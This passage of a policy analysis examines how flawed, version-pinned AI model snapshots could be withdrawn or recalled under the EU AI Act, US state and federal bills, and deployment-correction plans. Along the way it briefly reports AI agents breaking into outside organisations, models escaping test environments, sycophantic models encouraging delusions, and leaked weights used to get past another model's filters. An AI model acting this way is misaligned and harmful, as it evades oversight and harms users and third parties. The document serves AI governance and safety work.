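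Article 20 will affect some customers who pin model versions once it applies. A firm that sells a hiring tool built on a flawed snapshot is the provider of that tool, so it would have to act if the flaw put the tool in breach, even if the model's developer did nothing.

The Commission's AI Office already supervises most apps whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and the Claude app. It can order such an app withdrawn or recalled, but the new procedure centres on finding a breach of the Act, and most of the detailed safety requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The rules that do apply include bans on certain manipulative systems and, since December 2, on apps without reasonable safeguards against making sexual images of real people without their consent. Neither ban would easily cover sycophancy.

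### The steps before a recall

The AI Office prefers to start informally. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice". If these are not enough, it has three formal powers, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as a sequence:

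1. It can demand documents and information.
2. It can evaluate the model, with access through the API or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to help.
3. It can request measures from the provider, up to a recall.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request three types of measure from a model's provider. The Commission can ask the provider to meet its basic obligations, such as keeping technical documentation. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask for steps to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

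Christoph describes recall as the most extreme response to non-compliance or serious systemic risk. The Commission would probably use it that way, but Article 93 requires only that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". It does not expressly require an evaluation before a recall, and it makes discussions with the provider optional. The Commission could therefore act quickly in an emergency. Under EU product-safety procedure, which the Act extends to model providers, it would normally have to give the provider at least ten working days to respond, but it can skip this if the matter is urgent.

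A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on, for example, public health, and be able to spread widely through products built on the model. A sycophantic model with hundreds of millions of users could qualify on reach and health. But much weaker models flatter people too, so a provider could argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. If the Commission relied on Article 93's general wording instead, it might have to defend that choice in court.

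### Penalties

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to carry out a requested measure faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. Article 101 sets the same 3% ceiling for refusing to provide information or access to a model, although Christoph gives 1% for those failures.

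Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission cannot switch off a model itself, so a recall depends on the provider deciding that complying costs less than refusing.

The pressure on providers is stronger for apps than for models. If a provider ignores an order about its own app, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the provider's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. For models, Article 101 mentions daily penalties in its guidance on setting amounts, but its operative wording authorises only fines, and the largest single fine for the same company would be €600 million. The Commission therefore has a clearer way to press for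 the removal of a flawed version from ChatGPT than from the API, where pinned customers use it.

### No recall so far

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The office also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. A customer who found a flaw in a pinned snapshot could report it to the regulator through this channel, as well as telling the provider.

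Asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. The Commission may well know, but customers who pin a version would need the exact name of any snapshot it wanted recalled.

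In October, the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office questioned the companies after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. The companies may have a defence because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. A provider could not use that defence for a snapshot it was already selling.

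*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could open in December or slip to January. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening proceedings would not oblige either company to withdraw anything.

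The AI Office may also be too small to act quickly. Christoph writes that its unit for the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He compares its position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first cases under that law within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

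### What the code of practice asks

Most leading developers have also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how to meet the Act's obligations. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed.

The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Signatories decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. They promise that if a model exceeds that level, or soon will, they will restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again. A signatory should therefore act before the Commission asks it to.

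The code sets no deadline for withdrawing a model and gives no specific instructions for old snapshots that customers have pinned. But it does say that signatories should send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within ten days if it was involved in a death.

Every signatory must consider four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers models that strategically distort people's beliefs or behaviour, for example through deception. A model that flatters users because training rewarded flattery is not doing so strategically, so a provider could conclude that ordinary sycophancy falls outside this category. The code also calls for signatories to look for other risks, including risks to public health,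 where delusions and suicides would fit better.

### A flawed snapshot sold through two cloud companies

A hypothetical example shows how the law might apply to a pinned version. Suppose an American provider releases version B in the summer of 2026, makes it the default in its app and sells it to API customers as a dated snapshot. Two cloud companies also sell B in the EU. One passes requests to the provider's servers, and the other runs B on its own machines. B turns out to encourage delusions, so the provider restores version A in the app. Many European firms have pinned B, so they still use it, and their contracts promise 180 days' notice. The Commission then requests that the provider withdraw and recall B.

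#### Would restoring the default be enough?

Restoring A would not be enough, because the provider would still be supplying B and firms would still be using it. The table shows what each further step would probably achieve.

| Provider's action in the EU | Completes a withdrawal? | Completes a recall? |
|---|---|---|
| Restores A as the app's default | No | No |
| Closes B to new customers on every service | Only on the narrower reading | No |
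| Ends B on its own API but not through the cloud companies | No | No |
| Ends B, or redirects requests for it to A, on every service | Yes | Yes |

If the Commission had asked only for a restriction on consumer use, restoring the default might have been enough, depending largely on the wording of the request.

The Commission would also have to specify that it meant version B. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model. If A and B came from the same run, a request to recall "the model" could also cover A, the version the provider wanted to use as the replacement.

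#### Would it matter how old B was?

Providers have more time to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported a 2027 deadline for these models, and the exact date is August 2. OpenAI will shut down the last standard GPT-4o snapshots on its API in January 2027, before that deadline, but some fine-tuned versions on Azure could run until two months after it.

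The Act does not make clear whether the Commission could recall such a model before the deadline. The provider could argue that it was not yet in breach. The Commission could reply that the extra time applies to the provider's obligations, whereas Article 93 does not require a breach for a recall. The Commission's argument seems stronger if the model is dangerous, but no court has ruled on it.

#### Who would have to act?

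Under Article 93, the Commission can address its request only to the provider. The provider can stop B at the first cloud company by refusing that company's requests. At the second, the provider would need a contractual right to have B switched off.

The second cloud company might have no direct duty to help. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, so a company that resells only a model does not clearly qualify. It could count as a provider if it had commissioned B and sold it under its own name, but most cloud catalogues keep the developer's name. Christoph's analysis of the Commission's powers covers providers but not resellers.

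If the second company refused to stop, the Commission could fine the provider only if the provider's failure was intentional or negligent. A provider that had tried to enforce a recall clause would have a good defence, but one that had never asked for a clause might not, especially now that the Commission has publicly mentioned recalls. This problem could arise in practice, since Amazon already keeps some Claude models running for months after Anthropic retires them.

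The request would not bind European firms that had pinned B, but they would need a replacement. If a firm's own chatbot broke the law, a national authority would normally handle the case, because the AI Office's exclusive powers mainly cover apps built by the model's developer.

#### Could the notice period delay a recall?

The provider could not use its promise of 180 days' notice to delay an ordered withdrawal or recall, because a private contract does not override a duty under EU law. Some providers' contracts make exceptions to the notice period for safety or compliance. Without such an exception, customers might be able to claim compensation from the provider, depending on the law that governs the contract.

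Article 93 sets no deadline, however, so the Commission would have to choose one. EU law requires the Commission's measures to be proportionate, which is a reason to give hospitals and other essential services time to test a replacement. If B posed a systemic risk, the provider could offer to move customers within 30 days and filter the most dangerous requests in the meantime. The Commission could make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to settlements in EU competition cases.

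In the earlier worked example, customers send 2 million pinned requests a day. If the provider has 14 days to respond to the Commission and customers then leave steadily over 30 days, they would receive another 58 million answers from B, compared with 180 million over the contractual notice period. The calculation leaves out any investigation before the Commission's request, and that investigation could easily take longer than both periods.

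The request would apply only to the EU market, so the provider could keep selling B elsewhere. It might still find a worldwide withdrawal simpler, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

### US law

The main US state laws on advanced AI rely on disclosure and fines, not recalls. California came closest to requiring more with SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly shut down every copy it controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability for some customers' models, which might have helped with the second cloud company in the example.

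SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It gave no official a general power to order a recall, though the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings.

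California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state order a model off the market, and a developer could comply with it while continuing to sell a flawed snapshot.

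New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced that ban with requirements similar to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. They will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

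State attorneys general can also use general consumer-protection law, as eight did when they sued OpenAI in October 2026. A court could then order a company to change or stop selling a product, but that would probably take far longer than any provider's notice period.

Congress is considering stronger rules. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on September 24, 2026, that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Fines would be up to $250,000 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 180 days could cost $45 million, which a leading developer could probably afford. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill in September 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced systems without taking part in a federal testing programme,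 with fines starting at $1 million a day.

The US government has already forced a model off the market without any of these laws. Its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect within hours, far faster than the EU's procedure is likely to. But an order that bars foreign nationals would be poorly suited to a model that harms its users by flattering them.

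## A proposal for correcting deployed models without cutting off every customer

A provider that withdraws a flawed version, by choice or under a legal order, has to decide which customers lose it first and what they will use instead. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a plan for this. Providers would have several ways to restrict a model without shutting it down, and would agree on them with customers before anything goes wrong.

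The plan is for catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone design a new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues were unsure whether it would work for slower, more diffuse harms, which probably include sycophancy. Most of their tools would still be useful for a flawed snapshot that customers have pinned.

### Five restrictions and four stages

The plan sorts restrictions into five kinds. The last column below applies them to a customer who has pinned the flawed version.

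| Restriction on | Examples | Can the customer keep the pinned version? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block abusers, or keep access only for an approved list | Yes, if approved |
| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Yes, at lower volume |
| Capabilities | Filter answers, reset long sessions, stop fine-tuning | Yes, with fewer functions |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing | Only for permitted uses |
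| Everything (shutdown) | Remove the model from the market, power it off, destroy it | No |

One capability restriction that O'Brien and colleagues suggest, retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability, conflicts with pinning because it changes the weights. If the provider kept the same name for the retrained model, it would break its promise not to change the snapshot.

The proposed process has four stages. In preparation, the provider lists the threats it expects, sets the thresholds for action and decides who may act. During monitoring, it uses automated checks, user reports and the news to see whether those thresholds have been crossed. In execution, staff contain the harm, look for its cause and move customers to fallback systems. In follow-up, the provider makes repairs, tests the model before returning it to service, handles refunds and reviews what went wrong.

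A hypothetical case illustrates the stages. A company raises its hourly limit on prompts, which unexpectedly makes autonomous agents practical, and journalists find people using the agents to destabilise a small country. The company follows its existing playbook. It restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, tells the authorities and spends several months identifying the culprits before raising the limit again.

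In another case, the model itself misbehaves overnight while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team shuts it down immediately, because the plan already authorises this. Clear authority would reduce only the delays after someone notices a flaw, and OpenAI took about two days just to notice GPT-4o's.

### Contracts, fallbacks and exemptions

O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to give providers advance permission to correct their models. A clause would protect a provider when it restricts a model. Uptime guarantees would exclude emergencies, so that the provider would not feel pressure to restore a dangerous model. Some providers' retirement terms already let them retire a model faster for safety reasons, but this clause would also cover partial restrictions.

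In return, customers would know what to expect. Those in safety-critical fields would have to maintain a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. In an emergency, the provider would contact these customers first, then other businesses, and could notify individual subscribers by public notice and email. It might also owe refunds or credits.

Safety-critical customers could keep access to the model after everyone else has lost it. This works well when the danger is misuse, since a hospital is unlikely to use the model to design a pathogen. When the flaw is in the model's own behaviour, however, the exemption leaves the flawed model in use longest where errors are most serious. In the overnight case, approved customers keep receiving corrupted answers to about 15% of their requests until the full shutdown. An exemption for a sycophantic model should therefore come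 with limits on how the customer uses it.

The plan also allows the company to withdraw previous versions when it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. In the overnight case, the company does not restore any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour. An earlier version can share the flaw, as happened when OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic. Withdrawing previous versions also makes it harder to plan a fallback, since a customer whose backup is the previous model could lose both at once.

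### Dependence and the speed of withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues expected withdrawal to become harder as more customers built products on a model and used it for more sensitive work, and they worried that companies would become less willing to do it. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting abuse, after 16 hours. Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that invented facts, after three days, and few people had come to depend on either model.

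Later events fit this pattern. OpenAI removed the April 2025 version of GPT-4o about four days after its full release, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after launch. The GPT-4o versions that people had used for months took far longer to remove. Dependence may not fully explain the difference, because conspicuous flaws also tend to be discovered early. Fable 5 had a huge number of users by its third day, so how long users have had to build on a model may matter more than how many there are.

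### What later work adds

Research since 2025 mostly supports the call for preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for playbooks tested in exercises, with tools for returning to a known safe version. *AI Debris* (2026) treats withdrawal as a stage that needs its own management, including later changes to procurement contracts and a named officer responsible for the remaining risks.

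*AIR* (2026) offers an experimental test, though on a much smaller scale. It built an incident response cycle into AI agents so that they could detect a harmful action, contain it and repair the damage. The agents succeeded substantially less often when they had to improvise repairs without the structured steps, and more incidents recurred when the system could not write new rules after each one. This supports planning ahead, but an agent undoing its own mistake is very different from a provider moving thousands of customers. Nobody appears to have tested the full 2023 plan on real API customers.

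Monitoring is still weak. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard requirements for monitoring or reporting AI incidents. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The share could well be higher for sycophancy, since users noticed the April flaw before OpenAI's tests detected it.

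*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine API providers on how well they disclose changes after release, and the average was 44% of the maximum. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but none published enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in the provider's safety report. Six had terms that restricted benchmarking or competitive use in ways that could discourage independent tests.

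This affects the least disruptive corrections most. A provider can add a filter or change a system prompt without interrupting anyone, but customers may not know about the change and cannot easily check whether it worked. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring disclosure or a new evaluation when a model gains a capability, its behaviour shifts measurably, or a component such as a filter changes. This rule would cover corrections as well as upgrades.

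OpenAI has adopted part of the approach. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan with procedures for judging severity, alerting staff, containing the incident and finding its cause. The published description doesn't list types of restriction or set deadlines, so a customer cannot tell from it what would happen to a pinned snapshot. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a review after every incident, but OpenAI says it may conduct one if needed.

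### One flawed snapshot and three customers

Suppose a dated snapshot, B, is sycophantic and sometimes encourages delusions, while version A does better on the provider's sycophancy tests. A hospital uses B to summarise patients' notes and suggest diagnoses, a coding tool uses it to write software, and a companion app uses it for personal conversation. The plan does not give a timetable for such a case, but its restrictions could be combined as follows.

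| Customer | Day 1 | Day 14 | Day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Use restriction: B may summarise notes but not suggest diagnoses | Same restriction while staff test A on old notes | Shutdown of B; A or hospital staff take over |
| Coding tool | Frequency limit: B's traffic may not grow | Shutdown of B; requests go to A | A only |
| Companion app | User and capability restrictions: no new users, long sessions reset, messages about a crisis go to A | Shutdown of B; A takes over | A only |

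The hospital gets the most time to switch because a sudden outage could delay care, but the provider immediately turns off the function in which agreeing with a doctor's mistake would be most dangerous. The coding tool can test A automatically, so two weeks should be enough. The companion app poses the greatest danger, but its users may be attached to B, and warning them before it is shut down could make the loss easier. If B were urging people to kill themselves, the provider should still shut it down in the app on day 1.

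To illustrate the effect of staging with invented numbers, suppose that without staging all three customers would stay on B for the full 60 days' notice. Suppose also that the day 1 restrictions cut harmful answers by 80% at the hospital and by half in the companion app.

| Customer | Requests a day | Harmful share | Harmful answers in 60 days, no restrictions | With staged restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
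| Hospital | 100,000 | 0.5% | 30,000 | 6,000 |
| Coding tool | 1,500,000 | 0.1% | 90,000 | 21,000 |
| Companion app | 400,000 | 5% | 1,200,000 | 140,000 |
| Total | 2,000,000 | 1.1% | 1,320,000 | 167,000 |

Staging prevents about 87% of the harmful answers without cutting the hospital off. The companion app sends a fifth of the requests but accounts for 91% of the harm, so the provider can prevent the most harm by acting there. Shutting B down in the app on day 1, instead of allowing two weeks of grace, would reduce the total from 167,000 harmful answers to 27,000. The provider would have to weigh those 140,000 answers against the distress of an abrupt removal.

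The proposal assumes that the provider knows what its customers do. O'Brien and colleagues note that restricting use requires checking customers' identity and business, and that the people who use a customer's app are harder to identify. A companion app might have registered as a general chatbot, or it might reach the model through a reseller.

### Trial outages

Software companies sometimes switch off an old service for a few hours before retiring it, so that customers who have missed the notices discover that they still depend on it. GitHub (2025) did this with an old service for storing temporary files. It announced outages of four hours on April 1 and eight hours on April 8, then a permanent shutdown on April 15.

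A provider could do the same with a snapshot, making it fail for an hour on a quiet afternoon. The failure would affect the running software directly, whereas an email might go to a contractor who left last year. Kim found that several developers had learned of a model's retirement only from an error message. He also suggests putting a warning in every API response, which would interrupt nobody but help only customers whose software reads it.

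GitHub's two outages overlapped in the afternoon, so a job that ran once a day at a fixed time would have failed only if it was scheduled between 2 p.m. and 10 p.m. UTC, a third of the day. A monthly job would probably not have failed at all. Outages at different hours would expose more of these jobs but cause more disruption.

Providers can also run trials when no retirement is planned. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that the company began planned outages of Chubby, an internal service, because it had been so reliable that other teams assumed it would never fail. An AI provider could similarly ask customers to practise running on their fallback every few months.

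A trial outage still interrupts customers' service. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers meant to block access to one database out of a hundred and uncovered several dependencies they had not expected. A hospital should have staff ready before a trial begins, and may need to run the trial on a copy of its system. Trials also fail to identify customers whose software hides errors. If a flaw is dangerous, the provider shouldn't delay the shutdown to run a series of trials.

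### Replacements held ready

A customer can leave a flawed version the same day if it has already tested a replacement. The provider would keep at least one other version running and publish its known faults, and the customer would test its own prompts on that version before any emergency. This requires the provider to have hardware for a model that may get little traffic, and the customer to repeat its tests whenever either model or its own prompts change.

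Being able to switch models does not ensure that developers do so in time. Some developers send requests through an abstraction layer, software that lets an application use several models. In Kim's raw figures, 70% of projects with such a layer moved after the shutdown date, compared with 72% of those without. Kim writes that a layer makes the change smaller, but the median number of added lines was 20 with a layer and 8 without, perhaps because projects with layers are more complicated. Having been through an earlier retirement also made no clear difference to whether projects moved in time.

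Customers probably need to choose a replacement model in advance. A hospital could approve A for summaries in January and set its software to switch to A if the provider issues a safety notice about B. This is safer than an unexpected redirect because the hospital has chosen and tested the replacement. Two versions with similar training may share a flaw, so the replacement should differ from the flawed version in more than its date. Another company's model is less likely to share the flaw, though it takes more work to prepare.

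### Shorter notice for defects

Providers could publish a separate, shorter notice period for serious defects, perhaps 14 days, with immediate shutdown for the worst, instead of relying on an open-ended safety exception. Customers would then know how quickly they must be able to switch models.

The companies that issue website certificates already work this way. A certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site, and revoking it tells browsers to stop trusting it. In July 2024, DigiCert found that it had left out a required underscore when checking who controlled some web domains. The chance of a real mix-up was extremely low, but industry rules required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. In its report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the company counted 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, and warned that many customers in healthcare, telecommunications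 and other critical services could not replace their certificates in time.

A court granted one customer, Alegeus, a temporary order against revocation about 20 hours after the notice, according to the timeline in CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with TROs* (2025). DigiCert then gave everyone up to five days. According to Rowley's incident report, *DigiCert* (2024), the company tried to separate customers with exceptional circumstances from the rest, but customers began claiming them en masse and the reviews overwhelmed its staff. It abandoned the attempt and gave every customer who had not already finished until August 3.

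This is a warning for the 2023 plan. DigiCert confirmed that Alegeus had agreed to terms allowing revocation under the industry's rules, but those terms did not prevent the court order. The order was temporary and did not settle whether the terms were valid, but even a short delay matters in an emergency. The episode also shows that a provider should draw up its list of exempt customers in advance. Notices were another weak point, since some customers mistook the email for phishing.

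Still, DigiCert extended a 24-hour deadline to five days and met the new one, which is much faster than any ordinary model retirement. Replacing a certificate should be easier than replacing a model, because the new certificate does the same job and nobody has to retest prompts.

Shorter notice will leave more customers unprepared. Kim's estimates imply that halving the notice period multiplies the odds of a late move by about 2.6. They come from only 13 retirements and don't include emergencies, when customers might act faster. But of the late repairs he found, only 9% came within a week of the shutdown and 27% within a month. A 14-day deadline without a prepared replacement could leave many small services down for weeks.

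### Abuse of the power and loss of customers

A provider that can easily withdraw models might do so for convenience, describing an old, expensive model as defective to move customers to one that is cheaper to run or that it can charge more for. Customers could reasonably ask for evidence before accepting a shorter notice period, such as scores for the flawed version and its replacement on the same test. Refunds, and a rule against charging more for the replacement during the original notice period, would reduce the temptation. If the provider had to withhold details of a dangerous capability, an independent tester could confirm the defect.

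Governments could misuse the power too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require developers to be able to stop a model, end access to it, or suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use. The homeland security secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown over a catastrophic risk. The bill's sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants officials to restrict first and shut down only as a last resort, and argues that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the bill's risks for business continuity. Selective suspension would reduce those risks if officials used it instead of a full shutdown.

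Providers also fear that a cautious company will lose customers to a careless one. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies share information about dangerous flaws, or pool some of their losses through mutual insurance, as shipowners do. Without such an arrangement, a provider has a reason to set its threshold for action too high.

Kim's results suggest that the fear may be exaggerated. Only 8% of the projects that named a new model moved to a different provider, and those that reported a breakage were no more likely to leave. Another 16% added a second provider. But these were mostly small public projects leaving models that had an obvious successor. A bank that lost its model overnight might react differently, and a companion app's users might switch to whichever company still offered the personality they wanted.

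### When the provider no longer controls the weights

All these measures depend on the provider running the model or controlling whoever does. If the provider publishes the weights, it can later take down its own copy, warn people and release a corrected model, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the flawed version indefinitely. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

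Published weights are therefore the strongest form of pinning, and they preserve every flaw. If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, as some users demanded, it could not have fully recalled the model, even if evidence of harm had emerged later.

Giving copies to a few business partners is easier to reverse, since the provider knows who has them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require these partners to make corrections. The provider would still rely on each partner to comply and to have kept its copies from spreading, and the contracts would not bind anyone who stole a copy.

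Cloud companies might be able to contain some uncontrolled copies of a model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI runs in big data centres, whose owners could help identify and shut down a dangerous model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also focuses on the infrastructure that an uncontrolled system needs to run. Data centre owners could stop a companion service with millions of users, but not someone running a small model on a home computer.

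Copied weights can also force a provider to withdraw a different model that it still controls. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, one company's model leaks, and attackers use it to find ways past a second company's filters. The second company considers keeping its approved customers connected but fears that attackers will break into their accounts, so it shuts down its own model for everyone.
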